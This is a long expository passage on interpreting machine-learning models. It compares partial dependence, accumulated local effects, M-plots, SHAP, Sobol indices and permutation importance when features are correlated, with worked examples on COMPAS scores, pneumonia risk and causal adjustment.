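Partial dependence curves, individual curves and the H-statistic all use predictions for altered records. When the altered feature is correlated with other features, many of those records describe people who could not exist. Setting everyone's age to 25, for example, turns a 90-year-old with decades of high blood pressure into a 25-year-old with the same medical history. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

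A model still returns a prediction for such a record, but it had no similar cases in its training data, so the prediction is an extrapolation. The curve averages these extrapolations with ordinary predictions, and their share can be large. Apley and Zhu, in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal features that range from about 0 to 1. When the first feature is 0.3, the second almost always lies between 0.16 and 0.44. But if an analyst sets the first feature to 0.3 for every case, the second stays spread over its whole range, so about 70 percent of the altered cases fall outside those limits.

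### A region with no data

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation with a gap in the data. The outcome is

Y = 10 · X₁² + [X₂ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket adds 1 if X₂ is zero or more. Both features range from −1 to 1, but they are never both positive. Each of the other three quadrants contains a third of the cases. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 cases and drew the individual curves for X₁, with a dot at each case's actual value.

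The curves for cases with positive X₂ have no dots to the right of zero. They rise there anyway, roughly in proportion to X₁², because the forest carried over the pattern from cases with negative X₂. This happens to agree with the formula, but the data could not have confirmed it. A third of the cases have a positive X₂, so a third of the predictions averaged to get the partial dependence curve at any positive X₁ are for points in the empty quadrant.

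Another model could fit the same cases equally well but predict 1 everywhere in the empty quadrant. Its partial dependence at X₁ = 1 would be 7, while the true formula gives 10.3. Goldstein and colleagues expect different algorithms to extrapolate differently, and they think whether an extrapolation is acceptable depends on the application.

The dots are also useful with real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict diabetes in 332 Pima Indians. The partial dependence curve rises with skin thickness at the triceps, an indicator of obesity. But the individual curves that rise most belong mainly to younger people, for whom the effect of very thick skin is an extrapolation.

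### Same predictions, different curves

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model with two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. The model is f = x₁. A second model, g = x₂, makes the same prediction for every case that can occur, so no test on real cases could tell the two apart. But their partial dependence curves are different, and other models that agree with both can have stranger curves still:

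| Model | Both features 0 | Both features 1 | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | rises by 1 | flat |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | flat | rises by 1 |
| 3x₂ − 2x₁ | 0 | 1 | falls by 2 | rises by 3 |

Real features seldom match perfectly. But if they are strongly correlated, the data provide little evidence about how to divide an effect between them, and the division may depend on the type of model.

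In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) trained random forests and neural networks on data with two correlated features, only the first of which affects the outcome. The individual curves matched the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could be very different elsewhere.

The forests made systematic errors. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and an altered case has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Some trees will group it with real cases in which both features are near 0.1, and others with cases in which both are near 0.9. If half the trees do one and half do the other, the forest predicts 0.5 instead of 0.1. The second feature then seems to matter, and adding more trees doesn't correct this.

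The neural networks were unpredictable instead. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. Hooker and colleagues compare this to how complicated polynomials swing wildly outside the range of the data. The curve from a single network could therefore be wrong in either direction.

Apley and Zhu show how such errors affect partial dependence curves. They computed the outcome from their two nearly equal features as X₁ + X₂², without noise, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The curve for X₁ was much too high at low values because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where X₁ is small and X₂ is large. The curve for X₂ was too low at low values because of errors in the opposite corner.

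They then added noise and fitted a neural network to each of 50 new samples. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance, about as much as the noise allowed. Many of their partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation tests a model only on real cases, so a good score doesn't show that its predictions for altered cases make sense.

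### Averaging only over real cases

The simplest way to avoid extrapolation is to average the predictions only for cases that actually have the given value:

M(x) = E[ f(X) | the feature equals x ].

This is the conditional-mean plot, or M-plot. In practice, the analyst averages over cases close to x, because few cases have exactly that value. For the four people in the smoking example, the M-plot rises by 8 points, from 2 at age 40 to 10 at age 70, while the partial dependence curve rises by 6. The M-plot rises more because it includes an effect of smoking, since the 40-year-old doesn't smoke and the 70-year-old does.

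Friedman argued against the M-plot because it mixes the model's dependence on a feature with apparent effects that come only from the feature's correlation with others. Even if the model is additive, the M-plot generally doesn't recover the feature's own term unless the features are independent.

Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. Among cases with a given x₂, the average of x₁ is 0.9 · x₂. The M-plot for x₂ is therefore a line with slope 0.9, while the partial dependence curve for x₂ is flat because the model doesn't use x₂.

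Apley and Zhu compare this problem with M-plots to omitted-variable bias in regression, where a variable takes on the effect of a correlated variable that the analyst left out. In their decision tree example, the M-plots for the two features are almost the same, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's own method, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For age, it works like this:

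1. Divide the range of ages into intervals. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, so that each interval contains about the same number of people.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model twice, once with age set to the lower end of the interval and once with the upper end. Leave the person's other features alone, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences over the people in the interval.
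4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages to get the height of the curve at the upper end of each interval.
5. Centre the curve by subtracting its average height over the data.

Before centring, the height at x is

Σ (over intervals up to x) average of [ f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features) ],

where each average includes only the cases in that interval. If the model is smooth and the intervals become ever narrower, the sum becomes an integral. At each value z, the integral adds the average slope of the model among cases whose feature equals z.

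Here is the calculation for the four people and the invented risk model, using three intervals:

| Interval | People in it | Change in prediction | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 40, non-smoker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | 55, smoker; 60, non-smoker | 4; 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 to 70 | 70, smoker | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The curve rises by 7 points, compared with 6 for partial dependence and 8 for the M-plot. It is steeper than the partial dependence curve after age 60 because the only person in the last interval smokes, and age affects predictions more for smokers. But unlike the M-plot, it never compares a smoker's prediction with a non-smoker's.

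To centre the curve, Apley and Zhu count each person at the upper end of their interval. The average height is then (0 + 3 + 3 + 7)/4 = 3.25, and subtracting it gives −3.25, −3.25, −0.25 and 3.75 at ages 40, 50, 60 and 70. Adding the average prediction of 5 puts the curve back on the scale of the risk, with values of 1.75, 1.75, 4.75 and 8.75.

Taking differences within each person's record removes the contributions of features that don't interact with age. In the model x₁ + x₂², for example, changing x₁ doesn't affect x₂², so x₂² cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other. ALE therefore recovers every term of an additive model, as partial dependence does, even if the features are correlated. In Apley and Zhu's simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola for the decision tree and all 50 neural networks.

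### Bicycle rentals and computing time

Apley and Zhu also compared the methods on a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 11 features. One was the "feeling temperature", which takes humidity and wind into account. In the ALE plot, predicted rentals rise until about 26°C and then fall, while in the partial dependence plot they keep rising even above 40°C. Unlike the ALE plot, the partial dependence plot includes records such as winter hours with a feeling temperature of 40°C.

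The ALE plot agrees better with common sense, since few people want to cycle in extreme heat. But the partial dependence plot may still describe the network correctly, because the network may really predict many rentals for those impossible hours. Actual temperature is also a feature of the model, so the ALE plot shows how predictions change when the feeling temperature changes slightly and the actual temperature stays the same, whereas on a warmer day both would rise.

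ALE is also faster, because it needs only two predictions per case for one feature and four for a pair, however many intervals there are. With 50 grid values, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, each ALE plot took less than a second. With 100 grid values, partial dependence took about five seconds for each feature and eight minutes for each pair.

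For a pair of features, ALE measures how much the effect of one changes across a small interval of the other, using only cases that fall within small intervals of both. In the bicycle model, this showed that bad weather reduces predicted rentals most during rush hour. A plot of the interaction alone is easy to misread because it leaves out the general effect of bad weather. Around midnight, the plot rises as the weather gets worse, but the rise offsets only part of that general effect, so bad weather still reduces predicted rentals at every hour.

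### What ALE does not remove

ALE still alters each case, because it sets the feature to both ends of the case's interval. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore count it among the methods that extrapolate, though its altered cases stay close to real ones. If a single interval covered the whole range, ALE would compare the lowest and highest values for every case, exactly as partial dependence does. But very narrow intervals contain few cases, which makes the averages noisy.

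ALE can give different curves for models that make the same predictions on every real case. Suppose two continuous features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and one model predicts x₁ while the other predicts x₂. Their ALE curves differ because ALE changes one feature alone, and even a tiny change creates a case that never occurs. Only their M-plots are the same, because M-plots use unaltered records.

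Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as showing what would happen if one feature moved over its whole range while the others stayed fixed. Each part of the curve is calculated from different cases. The slope at age 30 comes from people aged about 30 and the slope at 80 from people aged about 80, so the total rise between those ages may not apply to anyone. If the feature is categorical, the analyst also has to put the categories in order, because the method calculates differences between neighbouring values.

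ALE can also hide interactions by averaging. Take the model x₁ · x₂, where both features have a mean of zero and are always equal:

- The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, because x₂ averages zero.
- The slope of the model as x₁ changes is x₂. Among real cases this equals x₁, so the ALE curve is the integral of x₁, which is x₁²/2 before centring.
- The M-plot shows the average prediction among real cases, x₁².

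The ALE curves for the two features add up to x², which is the model's prediction for real cases. The two M-plots add up to twice that, because each includes the effect of both features.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with correlation ρ. Apart from a constant, the ALE curve is ρ · x₁²/2 and the M-plot is ρ · x₁². If the features are independent, ρ is 0 and all three curves are flat, even though the prediction depends entirely on the two features. ALE reduces extrapolation, but positive and negative effects can cancel, so the analyst still has to look for interactions.

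### Should a curve describe the model or the data?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover how a model behaves on any input or only on inputs like those in the data. Much of this debate is about SHAP values, because calculating them requires a rule for filling in the features left out. One version draws the missing values from the whole population, as partial dependence does. Another draws them only from cases that share the known values, as an M-plot does.

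Janzing and colleagues defend the first version. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. The entered age can be changed without making the person older, and partial dependence shows the average effect of that change on the prediction. Calculating this effect requires no assumptions about how age and illness are related in the world. In their example, where f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, the second version gives half the credit to x₂, which has no influence on the model's output.

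The main objection to the first version is that it relies on impossible cases. As a result, models that behave identically in practice can get different explanations, as the table of three models shows. A defender can reply that the models do differ, and that the difference will matter if the features ever stop being equal.

Suppressor variables are a different reason for staying close to the data. A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and also records the weight of the clothes. A model can calculate body weight as x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the total and x₂ is the clothes. If the weight of the clothes is unrelated to body weight, the M-plot for x₂ is flat, but its partial dependence curve falls by 1 kg for every kilogram of clothing.

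Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general version. The task is to tell two groups apart. The average of x₁ differs between the groups, while x₂ has the same distribution in both. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model is then

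α · [ x₁ − c · (s₁/s₂) · x₂ ],

where α is a scaling constant. The partial dependence curve for x₂ has a slope of −α · c · s₁/s₂, so it is flat only if the noise is uncorrelated. The M-plot for x₂ is always flat. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the partial dependence slopes are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so the suppressor has the slightly steeper curve.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people assume such an association when told a feature is important, and that wrong explanations could reinforce false beliefs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that experts can't easily use explanations that assign importance to suppressors to check a model. A doctor might reject a good model for relying on a measurement that the doctor correctly believes is unrelated to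 the disease.

But the model does use the suppressor. If the scale for the clothes read 2 kg too high, the estimated body weight would be 2 kg too low, and the M-plot would give no sign of this. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time can also miss information that they carry only together. The flat M-plots for x₁ · x₂ with independent features are an example. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear problem, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome.

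Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features with both versions of SHAP, and set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the ranking from the version that ignores correlations. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model that version measures exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. Still, a rejected applicant needs to know how changing a feature would change the output of the bank's model.

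They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Here the version that accounts for correlations found more of the 40 genes. The model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group, so an explanation limited to those genes could miss others that affected the response.

The same version can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received credit although it wasn't in the model, because it is correlated with features that were. That credit is misleading as a description of the model's formula, but useful for detecting bias. If a lender removes a sensitive feature but the model relies on close substitutes, an M-plot of the predictions against that feature will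 show the difference between groups, whereas a partial dependence curve would be flat.

### Choosing between the curves

The suppressor example supports Chen and colleagues' view, because the flat M-plot and the sloping partial dependence curve are both correct. An M-plot is suited to comparing groups as they are, such as the average predicted risk of 70-year-olds and 40-year-olds, including all their differences in health. Partial dependence is suited to testing how the model responds to its inputs, for example when an applicant enters a different income or an instrument gives a wrong reading. ALE is usually better for describing how predictions change with age among realistic patients.

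Plotting the partial dependence and ALE curves together can show whether the feature interacts with others in the fitted model. If it doesn't, the curves have the same shape, however strong the correlations are. If the shapes differ, there is an interaction, but it may exist only where there are no data. Dots marking each observation's actual feature value on its individual curve can help show whether the model is extrapolating. Matching shapes are less informative, because opposing effects can cancel and leave both curves flat.

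Hooker and colleagues suggest marking the part of each individual curve that lies within a realistic range for that case, which requires an estimate of how the features are related. They warn against averaging only the marked parts, because different cases would then contribute at different ages and the effects of other features would be mixed into the apparent effect of age, much as in an M-plot. They also suggest fitting an additive model, either to the data or to the complex model's predictions for real cases. Its curves require no extrapolation, but they leave out any interactions.

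## Can the curves tell which features drive predictions?

Once an analyst has a curve for every feature, it is tempting to rank the features by putting the steepest curves at the top and the flattest at the bottom. But someone who says that age "drives" a model's predictions can mean three different things:

- The average prediction changes a lot when an analyst varies age.
- Differences in age account for much of the variation in predictions between cases.
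- The model predicts less accurately without age.

A feature that accounts for much of the variation in a model's predictions often also changes the average prediction and makes the model more accurate, but it doesn't have to. If increasing age raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half, age can account for most of their variation without changing their average. If an overfitted model responds to the last digit of a patient's record number, that digit accounts for some of the variation in predictions, but the model would be no less accurate for new patients without it.

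### Scoring a curve by how far it is from flat

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, turn the first meaning into a number. If a continuous feature has k distinct values in the data, its score is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve's heights at those values:

score = √( Σ [PD(xᵢ) − mean height]² / (k − 1) ).

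For a categorical feature, the score is (highest bar − lowest bar) / 4.

In the invented model of age and smoking, the age curve has heights of 2, 3.5, 5 and 8 at the four people's ages, so age scores 2.56. The bars for smoking have heights of 3.75 and 5.5, so smoking scores 0.44.

Dividing by four gives a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the estimate is too low for most yes-or-no features. If the cases are split evenly between the two categories, the standard deviation of the heights across cases is half the gap between the bars. A quarter of the gap is right only if about 7 percent of cases are in the rarer category. A ranking that mixes the two kinds of feature can therefore rank smoking too low.

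Greenwell and colleagues first tested the score on 1,000 cases from Y = 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ plus a little noise, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The curves are straight lines with slopes of 3 and −5, so the true scores are 3/√12 = 0.87 and 5/√12 = 1.44. The estimates were 0.90 and 1.48, although the paper lists each under the wrong feature. In a linear model whose features have the same spread, the score ranks features by the size of their coefficients.

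A harder test used ten features, of which only five affect the outcome:

Y = 10 · sin(π · x₁ · x₂) + 20 · (x₃ − 0.5)² + 10 · x₄ + 5 · x₅ + noise.

For a neural network trained on 500 cases, the score ranked the five relevant features highest. Two older methods, which calculate importance from a network's internal weights, each ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The score also handles x₃ well, because the feature's curve is a symmetrical parabola, which isn't flat even though the best straight line through it is. However, the test favors the score in one respect. Although x₁ and x₂ interact, their effects don't cancel, because their joint term is never negative when both lie between 0 and 1.

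The score needs only a model's predictions, so it works for models that have no built-in importance measure. In one example, dozens of models were combined to predict the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The frequency of the sound had a score of 5.48 decibels, and the angle of the wing had a score of 0.49.

The score gives every distinct value of a feature equal weight, however few cases have it. Greenwell and colleagues warn that outliers can therefore distort it, and suggest a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extremes. In the cervical cancer model of Inglis and colleagues, for example, the age curve mostly falls until 43 and then climbs steeply, but few patients are older than that. The score would count each of those older ages as much as an age shared by dozens of patients.

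### Shares of the variance

The analyst can avoid this by taking the curve's height at each case's age, so that common ages count more. Squaring the standard deviation of these heights gives the variance of the curve over the data, which has a precise meaning if the features are independent.

Any model can be written as its average prediction, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on. Statisticians call this a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *PDD-SHAP* (2022) explains that the terms correspond to partial dependence. A feature's own term is its centred curve, and a pair's term is what remains of the two-feature surface after subtracting both curves. If the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the predictions.

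Two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol follow from this:

first-order index = variance of the feature's curve / variance of the predictions

total index = 1 − variance of the partial dependence on all other features / variance of the predictions

The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from the feature on its own. The total index adds every interaction that involves the feature. First-order indices add up to at most 100 percent, and any shortfall is the share that comes from interactions. Total indices can add up to more than 100 percent, because an interaction counts once for each feature in it.

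In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where the effect of X₂ reverses with the sign of X₃, the variance without noise consists of 0.013 from X₁ (0.16 percent) and 8.333 from the interaction between X₂ and X₃ (99.84 percent). X₂ and X₃ account for nothing on their own, so a ranking by curves puts X₁ first, although it is by far the least influential of the three. The first-order indices add up to only 0.16 percent, which shows that they leave out most of the variance, but the flatness scores, 0.12 for X₁ and 0 for the other two, give no sign of this.

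Greenwell and colleagues also propose a score for interactions. The analyst fixes X₃ at a series of values, scores the curve for X₂ at each one, and takes the standard deviation of those scores. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the two features swapped and averages the two results. In the Goldstein simulation, the curve for X₂ is equally steep at every value of X₃ and only its direction changes, so the first half of the calculation gives 0. The size of the jump in the curve for X₃ varies with X₂, so the second half gives 1.44. The average is 0.72 and every other pair scores 0, so the method finds the interaction, but only because of the second half.

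When Greenwell and colleagues fitted boosted trees to data from the ten-feature formula, their interaction score correctly identified the interaction between x₁ and x₂, but the H-statistic was highest for two pairs of features that have no effect on the outcome. Anyone who ranks features by their curves therefore has good reason to calculate an interaction score too.

### Permutation importance and SHAP

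Permutation importance is the most common measure of the third meaning, accuracy. The analyst records the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and records the error again. The increase is the feature's importance. A stricter alternative is to remove the feature, train a new model and compare the two errors.

Another popular ranking uses the mean absolute SHAP value, which shows how far a feature typically moves a prediction from the average. Here are all the measures for a model that has learned the Goldstein formula perfectly:

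| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness score | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.16% | 0% | 0% |
| Total Sobol index | 0.16% | 99.84% | 99.84% |
| Increase in mean squared error after shuffling | 0.03 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| Increase in mean squared error after retraining without the feature | 0.01 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last four measures give the same order of importance but different ratios. X₂ is 625 times as important as X₁ by shuffling but 12.5 times by SHAP. The ratios differ because shuffling is scored by squared error, which exaggerates large differences, and because SHAP gives X₂ only half of its interaction with X₃. The relative lengths of the bars in an importance chart therefore depend heavily on the measure.

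Shuffling X₂ reduces accuracy twice as much as retraining the model without it, because both remove the correct contribution of X₂, but shuffling also adds the contribution of an X₂ value from another observation.

SHAP values and Sobol indices don't depend on whether the predictions are right. Suppose the true outcome is X, but an overfitted model predicts X + N, where N is irrelevant noise. If N varies as much as X, each accounts for half of the variance in the predictions. But shuffling N among new cases leaves the average error unchanged, because the shuffled values are as unrelated to the outcome as the original ones. A model retrained without N would be more accurate.

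Shuffling a feature and retraining without it can give different results when features are correlated. If a model averages the readings of two nearly identical thermometers, shuffling one of them makes its predictions much less accurate. Retraining without that thermometer barely reduces accuracy, because the new model can rely on the other. Retraining would therefore suggest that neither thermometer matters, although the model would be useless if both were removed. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that retraining compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. It also proposes examining a whole set of accurate models to see how much any of them relies on a feature, since one may use the first thermometer and another the second.

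*MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that when features are correlated, the increase in error from shuffling one of them is the sum of three quantities. The first is the variance the model can no longer explain after the feature is removed. The second is a version of the first that stays high even if other features carry the same information. The third has no clear interpretation and is zero when the features are independent. The first two are then equal, which is why shuffling gives exactly twice the loss from retraining in the table.

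Correlation also causes problems for Sobol indices. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls the need for independent inputs a major limitation, and according to *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024), the variance no longer divides neatly when inputs are dependent. An analyst also has to choose between the variance of the partial dependence curve and the variance of the M-plot. In the earlier example, the model predicts x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The partial dependence curve gives x₂ 0 percent of the variance, while the M-plot, which has a slope of 0.9, gives it 0.9², or 81 percent, on top of the 100 percent for x₁.

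### Age in a diabetes network

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) calculated Sobol indices for a small neural network that predicts diabetes from eight features. They trained it on 500 patients, and it correctly classified 82.5 percent of another 200. To estimate the indices, they ran the network on up to 65,536 artificial combinations of feature values. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices.

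Miao and Matveev then checked whether the leading features also mattered for accuracy. A network trained only on glucose, body mass index, age and insulin was right for about 80 percent of the test patients. One trained on the other four features (number of pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness and family history) was right for about 69 percent. The drop from 82.5 to 80 percent is five patients out of 200, so the four leading features seem to contain nearly all the useful information.

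The experiment provides little evidence about age itself, because the two networks differed in all their features at once. Age might have added nothing once the network had glucose and body mass index. The number of pregnancies also tends to rise with age, so the weaker network may have captured part of the age effect through that feature. The artificial combinations don't preserve this link, and some of them pair a very young patient with many pregnancies.

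Another reason for caution about insulin is that the network may partly respond to whether a patient had an insulin test. Three of the five patients whose records Miao and Matveev print have an insulin value of 0, which probably means nobody measured it.

They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most among patients. The leading features were glucose, body mass index, insulin and blood pressure, but not age. This doesn't contradict the Sobol result, because principal component analysis doesn't use the network's predictions.

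### Does age explain 60 percent of a COMPAS score?

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, asked how much of the variation in the COMPAS violence score comes from age. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but youth also raises the predicted risk. They were concerned that a judge who sees only the label "high risk" may take it as a sign of bad character when it mostly reflects the defendant's age.

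The regressions predict the raw violence scores of 4,020 defendants assessed before trial in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Each of 63 yes-or-no variables stands for one year of age. The prediction for a 30-year-old is then the average score of all 30-year-olds, so the predicted score doesn't have to fall in a straight line as age rises. Adjusted R² measures the share of the variance that a regression explains, with a small deduction for the number of variables, which here is less than one percentage point.

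| Factors in the regression | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior imprisonment | about 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors | 72% |

Removing age from the full regression lowers the share by 48 percentage points, while removing any other factor lowers it by 5 points or less. For the general COMPAS score, age alone explains 27 percent, and removing it lowers the share by 23 points.

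The 57 percent figure is the variance of an M-plot, because it comes from comparing the average scores of real people of different ages. It therefore includes the effect of anything that varies with age and affects the score.

As in the study by Rudin and colleagues, the data lack the questionnaire answers on education and work. The seven factors also leave out age at first arrest, a separate input to the score, so part of its effect shows up as an effect of age.

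A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a score is the sum of an age term and an employment term. Each term has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because young people more often lack steady work. The variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 2 · 0.5 = 3. For each point that the age term rises, the employment term rises by half a point on average, so the average score rises by 1.5. Age alone then explains 1.5²/3, or 75 percent, of the score's variance, although the age term's variance is only a third of the score's. If the analyst had the employment data too, removing age would reduce the share of variance explained by only 25 percentage points.

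So missing answers could inflate the figure. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge this for the 48 points, giving employment as their example. Missing answers could also make age look less important if older defendants scored worse on those questions, but that pattern seems less likely for education and work.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) found statistical evidence that ProPublica's data lack important inputs. They trained one model to imitate COMPAS scores and another to predict actual reoffending, using the same features. If a missing feature affects both the score and reoffending, the two models should tend to make large errors for the same people. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other risk scores. Adding 3,000 more people barely improved the imitation, which also points to missing features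 rather than too little data. But they tested a COMPAS score on a 1-to-10 scale, not the raw violence score, and the test doesn't show how much of the missing information is related to age.

By a rough estimate, at least three quarters of the drop in average violence scores between ages 18 and 40 also appears among the people with the lowest scores, who should have few or no points for anything except age. The age curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted to those lowest scores falls by about 1.9 points between the two ages. Stevenson and Slobogin added 5 to every raw score to make them all positive, and on that scale the average at 18 is twice the average at 40, so the drop equals the average at 40. That average should be below the overall average of 2.44, because scores fall with age and the average defendant is about 36. The drop in average scores should therefore be less than 2.44 points.

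This suggests that age itself has a large effect and isn't just a proxy for unemployment. However, Rudin and colleagues had to assume that some defendants of nearly every age had no points for education and work, which weakens the check. Northpointe's own guide, which Stevenson and Slobogin quote, says that age "carries a lot of weight" in the violence score.

Whether age enters the formula directly or through something like unemployment matters a great deal for an individual defendant. If the formula adds points for youth, every 19-year-old gets them, but if it adds points for unemployment, a 19-year-old with a job does not. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that the choice makes little practical difference because young people get higher scores in either case, which is true of young defendants as a group.

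Stevenson and Slobogin report in their published article that age explains almost 60 percent of the variation in the risk score. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, an article for the Prison Policy Initiative, quotes them as finding that "roughly 60% of the risk score it produces is attributable to age." This wording overstates the finding, because a share of the variation describes differences between defendants, not the make-up of anyone's score. A defendant of average age with a long record may have a high score for reasons unrelated to age. The share also depends on who is in the data. Among defendants aged 50 to 60, the fitted age curve falls by only about a quarter of a point, so age could explain very little of the variation in their scores.

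Sawyer also repeated that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds. That ratio depends on the 5 points that Stevenson and Slobogin added. If the averages were 4 and 2 with those points included, adding 10 instead would make them 9 and 7, and the younger group would score only 29 percent higher. The share of variance doesn't depend on the constant they add.

Stevenson and Slobogin could read the effect of age directly from the formulas of risk scores that publish them. In Virginia's sentencing tool for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old gets 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. These numbers are differences in height on the tool's own curves, so missing data can't distort them. They don't give age's share of the variance, which also depends on how many defendants are young and how many have such records.

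## Does the curve show what would happen if the feature changed?

Virginia's published formula shows how a score changes with the age entered, but not how people's behaviour changes as they get older. Partial dependence curves have the same limit.

A doctor who sees predicted risk fall as some measurement rises may wonder whether raising the measurement would help patients. That is a causal question, and even a model that predicts very well can lead the doctor to the wrong answer.

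### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from earlier research on the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learns readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

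The pattern in the data was real, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the care worked so well that these patients died less often than patients without asthma.

Suppose 25 percent of asthma patients would die if treated at home, but only 5 percent die in intensive care, where a hospital currently sends all of them. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5 percent risk for these patients, but that prediction holds only while they continue to receive intensive care. If the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 percent, 25 percent of its asthma patients will die.

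The project's researchers knew how to repair the networks, for example by removing the asthma feature, but decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might also have predicted low risk for pregnant women, for example, because these women receive intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient.

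The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained two decades later also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two groups also get earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit the model's terms for both conditions if further investigation confirmed this.

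Intensive care may not be the whole explanation for the asthma pattern. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, all the patients had severe sepsis and were in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6 percent of the 125 with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4 percent of the 2,327 without asthma. This is only a hint, because sepsis is a different illness and these raw rates don't account for differences such as age. Neither dataset shows how asthma patients would do without intensive care, which a hospital would need to know before sending them home.

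### When the curve equals a causal effect

Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to answer causal questions. That is a sensible default, but there are exceptions. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the partial dependence formula is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects without an experiment:

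average outcome if everyone's feature were set to x = average over everyone's other features of E[ Y | x, other features ].

Y is the actual outcome. A good model estimates the expectation on the right, and partial dependence averages it over the cases.

For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a treatment to 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones. The table shows invented death rates in percent.

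| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Patients who actually had this care | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 5 | 30 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Untreated | 10 | 40 | 16 | 25 |

Treated patients die more often because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Partial dependence averages over the same mix of mild and severe cases in both rows, so it correctly shows that treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 points. If the records didn't include severity, the model would predict from treatment alone, and its curve would show treatment raising the death rate by 9 points.

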